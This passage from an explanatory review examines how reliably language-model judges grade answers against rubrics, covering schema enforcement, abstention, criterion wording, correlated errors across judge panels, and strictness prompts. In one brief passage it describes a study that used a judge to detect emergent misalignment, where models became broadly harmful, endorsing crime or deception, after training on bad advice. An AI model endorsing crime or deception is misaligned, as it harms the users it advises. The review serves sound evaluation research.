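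Few studies directly measure the effect of field order in judges. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) compares the two orders and calls the answer-first version "adversarial", but its tasks have numerical answers. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) provides indirect evidence from hard maths problems. GPT-4o-mini scored about 60% when it could reason freely and 51% when its output had to be valid JSON of any shape, a difference that was not statistically significant. When it had to submit its answer through a function call, it wrote no reasoning and scored 10%.

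Judging may depend on written reasoning much less than maths does. In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) had judges grade AI agents' tool calls and compared the grades with those of a rule-based scorer. Step-by-step reasoning changed the judges' agreement with the scorer by at most 0.3 percentage points across 24 comparisons. Field order should also matter less for models that reason before they start writing the verdict.

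Putting the reasoning before the verdict is still the sensible default, because the judge writes the same amount of text in either order, but this order is unlikely to make a poor judge good.

### What "cannot tell" is for

If the schema offers only "met" and "not met", constrained decoding forces the judge to choose one even when it lacks the information to decide. *ClaimDB*, a fact-checking test with three labels, notes that guaranteeing a valid label sets a 33% floor on accuracy. With two labels, guessing would give about 50%. If the hotel's judge has to decide whether "section 7.3" is invented and hasn't been given the policy, the only verdict it can justify is "cannot tell".

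The scoring program also needs a rule for these verdicts. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* removes them from the denominator when it calculates a judge's accuracy. The same rule could inflate the hotel's scores. Negative criteria don't count towards the denominator anyway, so if the judge couldn't tell whether answer C invented a deadline, C would score 8/8, as if the judge had found no fault. Dropping a positive criterion can also raise a score. An answer that sends the guest to the desk but gets "cannot tell" on the fee would score 3/3, compared with 3/8 if the verdict were "not met". It would be safer to pass such cases to a person, or to report a range, which for answer C would be 0/8 to 8/8.

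The limited evidence on how judges use the option to abstain is mixed. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians abstained more often on harder questions, following the rubric's instruction to abstain when they lacked the expertise. The two models whose grades were closest to the physicians' never abstained. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, most of the language-model judges' abstentions were on one set of dialogues, and nearly all of those concerned a single criterion, error recovery. Those abstentions seem sensible, since a chatbot that makes no errors has nothing to recover from.

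An extra option can also draw a model away from answers it would have got right. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) added "Unknown" to the options in question-answering tests, and accuracy fell. Replacing "Unknown" with a synonym or a random word did not remove the problem, so the researchers attribute it to the presence of an extra option rather than the option's meaning. One model chose "Unknown" on 42.4% of a set of logic problems but only 0.2% of a set of science questions.

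These tasks did not involve judging, but they give us reason to count how often a judge answers "cannot tell" and to check whether people find the same cases hard. A judge that never uses the option may be very good or overconfident, and the count alone can't show which.

### Failures that a schema removes

The most obvious benefit of a fixed schema is that fewer verdicts go missing. When Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, enforced a schema with an explanation followed by a verdict, one judge's unreadable verdicts fell from about 24% to almost none. Missing verdicts can bias a result as well as shrink the sample. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* counts an unreadable verdict as a failure by the chatbot, so a flawless chatbot would score only 76% if 24% of the verdicts were unreadable.

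Enforcing a schema also prevents values of the wrong type. Two of the five small models that Chavan tested wrote prices on a receipt as text, such as "$4.98", where the schema required a number. Enforcement raised their accuracy on that task from 0 to 1, because they had read the prices correctly and only the format was wrong.

Other failures produce no error message. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, used a judge to study models that had become broadly harmful after training on bad advice. The judge gave each answer two scores from 0 to 100, one for alignment (low if the answer endorsed things like crime or deception) and one for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 on alignment and at least 50 on coherence.

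The probability-weighted average that Liu and colleagues used would have given finer scores, but it works only if every score is a single token. Nadaf ran a diagnostic before scoring anything and found that the judge wrote its numbers one digit per token. The averaging method uses only the first token, so it would have treated a coherence score of 85 as 8. Every coherence score would then have fallen below 50, and no answer could have counted as misaligned, even from the harmful models.

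Nadaf instead used constrained decoding to make the judge write a complete object, and took the whole number from it. A careful parser could also read a whole number, but the schema guarantees that there is one. The drawback was that the scores were coarse. Across 2,100 answers from one harmful model, the alignment scores took only ten of the 101 possible values, all multiples of five, and more than four fifths of the scores were 20 or 30. Because the cut-off was 30, the misalignment rate depended mostly on how often the judge wrote 20 instead of 30.

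### What enforcement does to accuracy

Luv Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured the effect of asking for JSON separately from the effect of enforcing it. Three open-weight models answered 200 grade-school maths problems, with five random seeds and their thinking modes switched off. They answered in free text, then with JSON requested in the prompt, and then with a JSON grammar enforced:

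| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced | Cost of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% | 1.2 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% | 4.4 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% | 25.3 points |

Asking for JSON raised the accuracy of two models and lowered the third's by 3.4 points. Enforcing JSON lowered the accuracy of all three, although Verma considers the gpt-oss-20b figure noisy. The large loss on Llama-3.1-8B has no clear explanation and was not predictable from the model's characteristics.

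Geng and colleagues, by contrast, found that constrained decoding improved accuracy by up to 4%, even on GSM8K, the source of Verma's maths problems. The effect must therefore depend on the combination of model, schema, prompt and software, so a figure from one combination is weak evidence about another.

Enforcing a schema during decoding can greatly reduce the accuracy of very small models. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, gave 1,000 short problems to each of three models with at most 1.7 billion parameters. When the schema moved from the prompt into the decoder, valid output rose from 61.5% to 100%, but correct answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. Usable correct answers fell only from 12.0% to 11.0%, because many of the correct answers in the first condition were in malformed objects that a program couldn't have used. One of the three models became more accurate.

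Ray's calendar test is harder to explain away. A model with 1.5 billion parameters turned 200 meeting requests into calendar entries, with and without an enforced schema. Every entry was valid in both conditions, but accuracy fell from 91.5% without enforcement to 48.0% with it. Almost all of the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting, which a calendar program would have accepted.

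With large schemas, enforcing the format can produce less valid output than describing it in the prompt. In *ExtractBench*, Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026) had six frontier models extract data from 35 PDF documents into schemas with 12 to 369 fields. With the schema in the prompt, 107 of the 210 attempts produced valid output. With the providers' own enforcement switched on, only 77 did. The providers support only part of the schema language and reject some schemas outright. For the CV schema, enforcement reduced the number of valid outputs from 26 in 42 attempts to none.

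In *ExtractBench*, GPT-5's accuracy on credit agreements fell from 86.9% to 70.0%, while GPT-5.2's accuracy on research papers rose from 6.2% to 51.0%. In the first condition, the GPT models had often returned nothing when the task required a long output.

Other studies found small effects or gains. In Singh, Khurdula and colleagues' benchmark, enforcement changed the share of correct values by −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026), which tested four models as ordering agents, found changes of −1.7 to +4.3 points, but only the smallest model's gain of 2.0 points was statistically significant. Four of Chavan's five models became more accurate, the exception being the best model. The largest gain, from 0.77 to 0.99, was in a one-billion-parameter model that had often produced invalid output.

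Enforcement also takes some computing time. Verma measured a 5% to 21% drop in tokens per second. Chavan found that one system prepared a schema in 4 to 8 milliseconds, while another took several seconds on average and 19.5 seconds for the most complicated schema. A judge that uses the same schema for thousands of verdicts should need to prepare it only once, if the software stores the result.

### How far these results apply to judges

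Most of these studies tested extraction, arithmetic or tool calls, and enforcing a schema should do less harm when the task is judging. The hotel's schema has four fields and no nesting, so it is unlikely to run into the limits that *ExtractBench* found. It also has a field for reasoning, which the schema in Ray's main experiment lacked. GPT-4o-mini did worst in *Capacity, Not Format* when it submitted an answer without any working. Llama-3.1-8B's loss is more worrying for anyone who uses a small open-weight model as a judge to save money.

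A few results come from tasks closer to judging. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) had eight models approve or deny requests and measured how much an emotional story changed their decisions. The change was −0.5% with a JSON schema and −0.8% in free text, a negligible difference. This is mildly reassuring, although it concerns the models' resistance to irrelevant detail rather than their accuracy. In *When JSON Is Not Enough*, schema enforcement reduced the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B accepted unsafe orders from 13.3% to 8.3%. Accepting an unsafe order is much like a false pass, so here the schema helped the same model that did so badly on Verma's maths problems.

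Verma, Saha and colleagues tested how prompt format affects judges. A structured prompt, which asked for a JSON object with a separate score for each of four qualities, brought one judge 4.8 to 6.5 points closer to the rule-based scorer than a free-form prompt did. With a different judge grading a different model, the gain was smaller and became a loss on hard items. The structured prompt also contained more detailed grading instructions, so the JSON may have had little to do with the gain. The experiment compared two prompts, so it doesn't show how enforcing a format affects a judge.

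Ray recommends letting a model reason in free text and applying the schema only afterwards. A judge would write its critique in one call and turn it into an object in a second, short call. Ray's calendar test doesn't show that this works. Its "delayed" condition only repackaged answers that the model had already produced without enforcement, so it was bound to get the same 91.5%. The two-call method also costs more, and the second call could misread the critique. The hotel would do better to start with a single call and run its judge on the same set of human-graded answers with enforcement on and off. If balanced accuracy is about the same, it can keep the schema and skip the second call.

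## How accurately judges apply a single criterion

A verdict that fits its schema can still be wrong. The best judges of 2026 are right about nine times in ten when they apply one clearly worded criterion to one answer, roughly as often as a trained person. Some older and smaller judges do little better than guessing.

### Criteria on which judges disagree

*RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 3,486 items from existing tests of instruction following. One criterion is that a travel itinerary gives a recommended length of stay for each destination. People wrote or checked the criteria, and nine open-weight models wrote the answers.

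The labels came mostly from language models. Four judges (DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) first graded each answer against its whole list of criteria, and Pan and colleagues discarded every criterion on which all four agreed. The four then judged the remaining criteria again, one at a time, and wrote down their reasons. If all four now agreed, their verdict became the label and the item joined the "easy" set. If they disagreed, two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the reasons and gave their own verdicts. If those two agreed, the item joined the "hard" set; otherwise, Pan and colleagues dropped it. People who labelled 160 of the items matched the models' labels 85.0% of the time (kappa 0.70).

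These are some of the balanced accuracies:

| Judge | Easy items | Hard items |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.2% | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% |
| o3-mini | 87.2% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9% | 63.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not tested | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | not tested | 72.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not tested | 83.0% |
| o3 | not tested | 84.8% |

Pan and colleagues built the hard set from items on which four judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, disagreed. At least one of the four was therefore wrong on each item, which lowers their scores. The score for o3 is probably too high, since o3 helped to set the labels. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro did not help with the labelling, so the 27-point gap between them is more informative. Both sets leave out the criteria on which the four judges agreed at once, so the scores probably understate accuracy on ordinary criteria.

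Pan and colleagues also compared judging the whole list of criteria at once, without written reasoning, with judging one criterion at a time after reasoning in writing. Balanced accuracy was higher with the second method, rising from 61.0% to 77.4% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 63.4% to 82.2% for GPT-4.1. Each of the two changes added about 7 to 12 points.

The gain from separate calls is partly circular, though. The judges had disagreed on every test item when they saw the whole list, and the labels for the easy items are the verdicts that GPT-4.1 and the other three gave one criterion at a time. On the hard items, where the four had disagreed under both arrangements, separate calls with reasoning gained only 5.2 points for Qwen2.5-32B and 4.2 for GPT-4.1. The gain from reasoning stayed at 7 to 12 points, far more than the 0.3 points that Verma, Saha and colleagues found for judges of tool calls,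 perhaps because disputed criteria need more careful checking.

A chatbot's score can change a great deal depending on whether the judge checks all the constraints in one call or each in a separate call, and whether it reasons about them. When given the whole list and no reasoning step, GPT-4o judged that a chatbot's answers met 80% of the constraints, while GPT-5.1 put the figure at 55% for the same chatbot. With separate calls and reasoning, three judges gave it scores between 62% and 74%.

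### Long reports and coding sessions

In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested 18 judges on much longer material. Of their 2,458 items, 1,615 concern research reports averaging 7,100 tokens, and 843 concern records of AI agents working on software, which average 49,400 tokens. Two groups of people labelled every item independently and agreed on 90.4%, with a kappa of 0.81. Peng and colleagues then settled the disagreements by going back to the evidence. They had already removed about 6% of the criteria as ambiguous or impossible to check.

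Balanced accuracy on the research reports, for five of the judges, was as follows:

| Judge | Overall | Format | Numbers | Logic | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 95.6% | 93.8% | 95.7% | 93.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 93.6% | 91.9% | 91.2% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 95.1% | 93.3% | 86.4% | 91.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 91.7% | 90.6% | 83.9% | 86.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 49.7% | 51.3% | 53.4% | 52.2% |

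The same judges did as follows on the coding sessions. "Task" covers the requested result, "planning" the agent's tracking of its own progress, and "rules" the instructions from the system and the project:

| Judge | Overall | Rules | Tools | Planning | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 89.4% | 88.9% | 89.7% | 92.6% | 86.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.5% | 87.3% | 90.3% | 83.7% | 84.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.0% | 89.0% | 81.8% | 82.7% | 86.5% |
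| Qwen3.5-9B | 71.6% | 66.8% | 74.0% | 74.0% | 71.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.7% | 55.2% | 72.0% | 62.8% | 56.8% |

Peng and colleagues measured the accuracy of two groups of human annotators by comparing their original labels with the final ones. The annotators averaged 94.5% on the reports and 90.5% on the coding sessions. These figures are slightly too high because the final labels were developed from the annotators' own. The best judge in each domain is therefore about as accurate as a trained annotator.

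A judge's release date seems to matter more than its size. Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B are almost equally small, but on reports the newer Qwen model came within seven points of the best judge, while Llama, from 2024, was at chance. On the coding sessions, Qwen was 18 points behind the best judge.

The figures in the planning and tools columns are rough because each column covers only about 90 items. In coding, 145 of the 843 items are labelled "not met". If planning has the same mix, it has about 15 failures, and changing the verdict on one of them would move a score by about three points.

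*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found lower accuracy on HealthBench's consensus criteria. Gemini 3.8 Flash matched the physicians' majority on 79.6% of verdicts, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 76.4% and GPT-5.6 Luna on 70.4%. These are cheaper models, and physicians often disagree about these criteria, so judge error may not explain all of the mismatches.

A judge that is 92% accurate on each criterion would get all 12 criteria right on only 0.92¹² = 37% of answers, assuming independent errors. Twelve is the median number of criteria in the HealthBench set that Agnoli and colleagues graded. Even with all 12 right, the judge would miss any invented claim that no criterion covers.

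Long material also strengthens the case for judging each criterion in a separate call, which made no consistent difference in the earlier studies of shorter answers. Peng and colleagues tested several criteria per call with six judges, on a fifth of their items. On research reports, the effect ranged from a loss of 6.5 points to a gain of 2.3. On coding sessions, five of the judges did 20 to 35 points worse with five criteria per call. A judge of hotel answers a few sentences long has much less to search through, so combining criteria would probably do less harm.

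### Overlooking a requirement and adding one

Peng and colleagues read the leading judges' wrong verdicts and found two main kinds of error. In one, which they call partial satisfaction, the judge accepts an answer that meets only part of the criterion. For example, one criterion required a table row to include a study's title, its F-test and industry diversification. The row gave the market, study period and main conclusion instead, but Qwen3.5-27B marked the criterion as met.

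The other error is requirement expansion, where the judge demands something the criterion doesn't ask for. For example, one research answer described GitHub's filters for code that matches public code. The human label was "met", but Claude Opus 4.7 marked the criterion as not met because the answer did not explicitly call the filters a necessary mitigation measure.

A judge could easily overlook a requirement or add one when applying the hotel's criterion "States that cancelling within 48 hours of arrival costs a fee". It might accept "late cancellations may cost a fee", which leaves out the 48 hours, and so produce a false pass. It might also produce a false fail by rejecting a correct statement of the rule because it doesn't give the amount of the fee. With a negative criterion the effects are reversed, because a verdict of "met" lowers the answer's score.

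A judge may also replace the criterion with its own standard for a good answer. One criterion required the agent to write to the user in Chinese, but DeepSeek V4 Pro accepted English on the generally sensible grounds that the user had written in English.

A judge may lean towards one of these errors in one domain but not in another. GPT-5.4 was strict about coding sessions, often treating optional steps as required, but it readily accepted partial reasoning in research reports. Claude Opus 4.7 was more permissive about coding and stricter about reports.

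### When the criterion is reversed

If a judge really applies the criterion, reversing the criterion's meaning should reverse the verdict. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tried this on 1,000 HealthBench conversations. Gemma 7B and Llama 3.1 8B wrote the answers, and Mistral 7B rewrote the criteria to mean the opposite. The only judge was Qwen2.5-7B, which graded each answer against both versions:

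| Verdicts on the two versions | Gemma's answers | Llama's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict flipped | 16.8% | 32.2% |
| "Not met" both times | 82.4% | 64.7% |
| "Met" both times | 0.8% | 3.1% |

In nearly all the failures, the judge said "not met" to both versions of the criterion, which can be correct, so this result may be less damning than it looks. If the original criterion is "Recommends a booster" and the reversed one is "Advises against a booster", an answer that never mentions boosters meets neither. Bagaria and colleagues checked by hand that the reversed criteria had the intended meaning, but the test works only if every answer must meet exactly one of the two versions.

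Their companion experiment avoids this problem by keeping the criterion fixed and changing the answer. For each of 493 criteria, Mistral wrote one answer meant to meet the criterion and one meant to violate it. Qwen2.5-7B got both verdicts right in 37.7% of the pairs and both wrong in 17.8%, where guessing would give 25% for each. These results give a balanced accuracy of about 60%. Some of Mistral's answers may not have met or violated the criterion as intended, but the result is close to the 65.2% that the same judge scored on Pan and colleagues' easy items.

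The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, was weak. Bagaria and colleagues write that their findings do not reflect a limit of model capacity, but an experiment with one small judge can't establish that. The experiment is a good reason not to use Qwen2.5-7B as a judge, though it is poor evidence about current models.

Newer judges do respond to changes in the criterion they are given. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested four low-cost judges on whether AI agents had behaved safely, first under a strict policy and then under a lenient one. Between 32% and 71% of the verdicts changed, almost all of them from unsafe to safe, as they should. Although this is a shift of threshold rather than a reversal, it shows that the judges took the policy into account.

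When Weng and colleagues reworded the policy without changing its meaning, the same judges also changed up to 9.1% of their verdicts, beyond the variation between identical runs. For three of the four judges, moving the exceptions into their own section at the start was the most disruptive change.

Negation causes similar trouble. Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, wrote 12 criteria for emotional-support conversations in Korean, each in an affirmative and a negated form with the same meaning. Six low-cost judges gave different verdicts on the two forms in 12.1% of cases when the criteria were in English and 14.1% when they were in Korean. At least one verdict in each conflicting pair must be wrong, which shows, without any human labels, that at least 6% of the verdicts with English criteria and 7% of those with Korean criteria were errors.

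Claude Opus 5.5 did much better. On short conversations written for the test, it contradicted itself in none of the English cases and 3.5% of the Korean ones. It also reasoned before answering, which the others did little or not at all. It may have had an advantage because Claude drafted the materials.

In one of the errors, Claude Haiku 4.5 was judging the criterion "the counselor does not finish the final turn without summarizing". It correctly noted that the counsellor had summarised, but then returned "violated". In *Agreement Without Alignment*, the same model explained why an answer failed a criterion and then passed it. That criterion was also negated, since an answer met it only if it did not ask the user for more information.

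The judge's age and size therefore explain much of the reversal result, but cheap current judges still sometimes read the evidence correctly and apply the rule backwards. A rubric writer can reduce this risk by wording each criterion as something the answer does, even when that is a fault. For example, "Gives any deadline other than the 48-hour one" is safer than "Does not give a deadline other than the 48-hour one".

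### Why more judges may not help

An obvious remedy for a judge's mistakes is to ask several judges and take the majority verdict. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time and make their errors independently. The majority is right when all three are right (0.8³ = 0.512) or exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384), so it is right 89.6% of the time. With nine such judges, it would be right 98.0% of the time.

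Now suppose that 10% of the items mislead every judge, and that on the other 90% each judge errs independently one time in nine. Each judge is still right 0.9 × 8/9 = 80% of the time, but the majority gains much less:

| Errors | One judge | Three judges | Nine judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 80% | 89.6% | 98.0% |
| Half shared by every judge | 80% | 86.9% | 89.9% |
| All shared | 80% | 80% | 80% |

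In the middle row, no number of judges can get past 90%, because they outvote only the errors they don't share.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much real judges share. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the label was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli converts the average correlation between two judges' errors, r, into a number of effective votes for a panel of k judges:

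effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could raise this to at most 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%, while a majority of nine independent judges with the same individual records would have been right on about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree, so some of the answers counted as wrong may be reasonable minority opinions.

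*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* also found that judges from 2026 tend to make the same mistakes. The paper includes Jev, a classifier that assigns a probability to each permitted verdict and writes no text. On 84 items where Jev was confidently wrong, three language-model judges gave the same wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. The same comparison for a second classifier, Perplexity's Decider, gave 86.5% against an expected 47.9%. No jury significantly beat the best of its comparable members in any condition tested.

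Those items used rating scales with several levels, and most of Jev's confident errors were on ones where the human raters had disagreed. The overlap in errors was smaller on HealthBench's yes-or-no criteria, where the language models repeated 44.4% of the Decider's confident errors, against 24.8% expected by chance.

Peng and colleagues found even less overlap in the judges' errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 shared on average 16.1% of their errors on research reports and 20.6% on coding sessions. Independent judges of about the same accuracy would share at most about 7% and 13%. The overlap may be lower than in the other studies because Peng and colleagues removed ambiguous criteria, whereas with a rating scale all the judges can adopt a convention that the human raters didn't use. If so, a mixed panel would be most useful on narrow, factual criteria, but Peng and colleagues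 did not test such a panel.

Taking five votes from the same judge instead of one changed balanced accuracy by between −0.1 and +4.3 points on coding sessions, and by at most 1.1 points on reports. Repetition reduces random variation, but it makes consistent errors more common. If a judge has a 40% chance of being right about a criterion, the majority of three votes is right only 35% of the time. One judge, GPT-OSS-120B, was wrong more often than right on about a fifth of the coding criteria, and its overall score was 3.6 points lower with nine votes than with one.

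Disagreement between judges is still a useful warning that a verdict may be wrong. On Pan and colleagues' human-labelled set of 506 items, their four judges were right 96.6% of the time when they all agreed. When they disagreed, the majority was right only 69.5% of the time, less often than o3 on its own (79.9%). So it makes sense to send split verdicts to a person. It also makes sense to check a sample of the unanimous ones, since Kohli's nine judges were right on only 90.9% of the items they all agreed on.

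### Clearer criteria can produce agreement without accuracy

Disagreement among judges might also be a sign of badly worded criteria. *Agreement Without Alignment* tested whether rewriting such criteria makes judges more accurate. Five judges from three companies graded answers, and Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote the parts of the rubric on which they disagreed most, using their verdicts and reasons but no human labels.

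On news summaries, rewriting the disputed clauses raised agreement among the judges from 0.577 to 0.646 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that works for more than two raters. Rewriting an equal number of other clauses left agreement at 0.572, so the choice of clauses mattered. But the judges' rank correlation with expert ratings went from 0.501 to 0.494, a change too small to distinguish from zero.

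Neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the study's criteria on HealthBench or on a set of dialogues. The HealthBench test was weak because the edits affected only 5 of the 34 criteria and 15% of the items.

The hotel's criterion "Sends the guest to the front desk" could run into the same problem. Some judges might accept "contact the hotel" and others might not. An editing model could get all the judges to agree by adding "or any other hotel contact". But if the hotel meant the front desk, because only the staff there can waive a fee, the judges would all be wrong. The hotel can use the disagreement to find the unclear criterion, but someone who knows the policy has to decide what the criterion means.

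## What instructions to be strict do to the grades

A developer whose judge passes too many bad answers may add a strictness instruction to the prompt, telling the judge to be harsh, withhold credit or fail anything doubtful. This usually lowers the grades, but it helps only if the lower grades go to the worse answers. In one large experiment, two short sentences led some judges to give almost everyone zero.

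### Whether judges are too generous

The worry behind these instructions has some basis. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had four small open-weight models judge whether passages were relevant to search queries, and compared their labels with human ones. When the only options were relevant and not relevant, the models rated 19% to 45% of the passages too high and only 2% to 11% too low. On a four-level scale, they rated 45% to 67% too high, though they mostly did this by labelling useless passages "related", not "perfectly relevant". They were also about as confident in their wrong labels as in their right ones, so filtering out low-confidence labels would not have helped much.

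The same models did better at comparing two passages. Swapping the order changed their choice on 24% to 45% of the pairs, but when they picked the same passage in both orders, they were right 85% to 93% of the time. So part of the problem seems to be that their threshold for "relevant" is too low.

The gap was much larger in the Polish appeals-board exam from Nagl's review, in which a judge gave high marks to rulings that the examiners had failed. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, report that the judge was GPT-4o and that its eight criteria came from the examiners' own documents. The criteria for legal language, vocabulary, clarity and general style were worth only 10 points together, so most of the gap of at least 48 points must have come from the criteria for law, facts and the form of the ruling. The test used one judge, which is now an old model, and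 three rulings.

Other judges are too harsh by default. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) found that 11 of 12 judges marked Portuguese essays lower than the human reference, and all 11 judges tested on English essays did the same. The same judge can also be too harsh on one exam and too lenient on another. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) gave 17 open-weight models the same instructions for grading two university exams. Thirteen of the models marked the first exam too low on average, and 15 marked the second too high. A developer should find out which way a judge errs before telling it to be stricter.

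### Moving the pass mark

Suppose the hotel from the earlier sections has 100 chatbot answers, of which 20 contain a fabrication and 80 are sound. It runs the same judge with a neutral prompt and then with a strictness instruction. The numbers are invented:

| | Neutral prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated answers failed, out of 20 | 6 | 12 |
| Sound answers failed, out of 80 | 4 | 24 |
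| Balanced accuracy | 0.625 | 0.65 |
| Share of failed answers that are fabricated | 60% | 33% |

The strict prompt catches twice as many fabrications but also fails six times as many sound answers, which the hotel would miss if it counted only the fabrications caught. Balanced accuracy barely changes, because the judge gains 30 percentage points on the fabricated answers and loses 25 on the sound ones. The judge has mostly raised its pass mark and is hardly better at telling good answers from bad.

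Moving the pass mark can still be worthwhile. The hotel gets about 3.3 more false fails for each additional fabrication it catches. If it has to honour any waiver its chatbot invents, it may accept these false fails and have staff read all 36 failed answers instead of 10. If it only wants to know which of two chatbots fabricates less, it gains very little, because by Collot and colleagues' formula the measured difference between the chatbots would be 30% of the true difference instead of 25%.

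If the judge returns a score instead of a yes or no, the hotel can get the same effect more easily by raising the score an answer needs to pass, without changing the prompt. It can use human-graded answers to choose the new pass mark, and change it later without running the judge again.

### A harsh teaching assistant

Habibullah and colleagues tested a strictness instruction on real exams at a Saudi university. In the first exam, 570 students wrote code for computer-vision tasks worth 35 points. Two people graded every student independently, and their totals differed by 2.61 points on average. The second exam, in machine learning, had 1,038 students and was worth about 65 points. The two human totals differed by 5.13 points on average.

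The judge saw one question at a time, with the student's code, the rubric, a reference solution and a breakdown of the points for each part. It returned a score and a written rationale. The neutral prompt began "You are a strict but fair teaching assistant", so even this version asked for some strictness. The strict prompt replaced that sentence with three others:

- "You are a HARSH teaching assistant."
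- An instruction to "award the MINIMUM defensible score" for any task that is incomplete, has bugs or departs from the rubric.
- An order to "never give partial credit" for a task whose code fails to run properly.

The table gives the average error for some of the judges, meaning the average distance in points between the judge's total and the mean of the two human totals:

| Judge | Vision exam, neutral | Vision exam, strict | Machine-learning exam, neutral | Machine-learning exam, strict |
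|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.31 | 26.04 | 13.16 | 29.58 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 3.66 | 26.03 | 8.96 | 17.32 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 3.51 | 24.52 | 8.61 | 11.06 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 4.50 | 14.91 | 11.12 | 5.58 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 3.14 | 3.78 | 10.10 | 6.04 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.54 | 5.17 | 4.37 | not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.43 | 4.43 | 3.54 | 3.70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.86 | 2.75 | 3.40 | 3.67 |

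Habibullah and colleagues define a collapse as an average error of 8 points or more on the vision exam, about three times the difference between the human graders. All 17 open-weight models stayed below that limit with the neutral prompt, but 14 crossed it with the strict prompt. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small gave practically every student zero, and GLM-4-9B gave an average of 0.56 points out of 35.

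Larger models were not reliably more robust. The error of GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters, rose from 5.66 to 21.02. The two largest models stayed within the limit, but both belong to the Qwen family, so their robustness may not be due to size.

The closed models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all stayed within the limit on the vision exam, although they gave lower marks. GPT-5.5 had already marked 1.65 points below the human graders on average, and the strict prompt widened the gap to 4.25 points. It was slightly more accurate with a lenient prompt, which gave an error of 2.25.

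With the strict prompt, Gemini Flash-Lite, a cheap closed model, raised its pass mark but changed little else. Its average total fell by 3.7 points, but the rank correlation between its totals and the human ones only fell from 0.84 to 0.83. Adding 3.7 points to every total would have undone most of the harm. If a judge gives everyone zero, no adjustment can recover the order of the students.

### Two sentences that withhold credit

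The word "harsh" contributed little to the collapse. Habibullah and colleagues replaced it with "strict", "rigorous" or "fair" and kept the two sentences about withholding credit. The choice of adjective changed the average error by only 0.94 to 2.15 points across five models. Mistral Small still had an error of 25.05 when described as a "fair" teaching assistant.

They also tested each sentence on its own in three models, with the "harsh" opening in place. These are the errors on the vision exam:

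| Judge | Neutral prompt | "Harsh" opening only | With the minimum-score sentence | With the ban on partial credit | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 7.49 | 9.37 | 15.55 | 12.92 | 20.26 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 3.66 | 5.62 | 10.33 | 26.04 | 26.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.31 | 8.46 | 23.45 | 26.04 | 26.04 |

The ban on partial credit alone made two of the three models stop grading. The minimum-score sentence impaired the third model's grading more than the ban did. Two milder prompts contained neither sentence and asked for "rigorous" or "exacting" grading and precision in applying the rubric. Each pushed only 2 of 13 open-weight models over the limit.

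The ban contradicts the rubric, which awards points for parts of a task. It also depends on something the judge could not observe, because nobody ran the code during grading and the judge was not given the output of earlier runs. The experiment did not test how much this second fault mattered.

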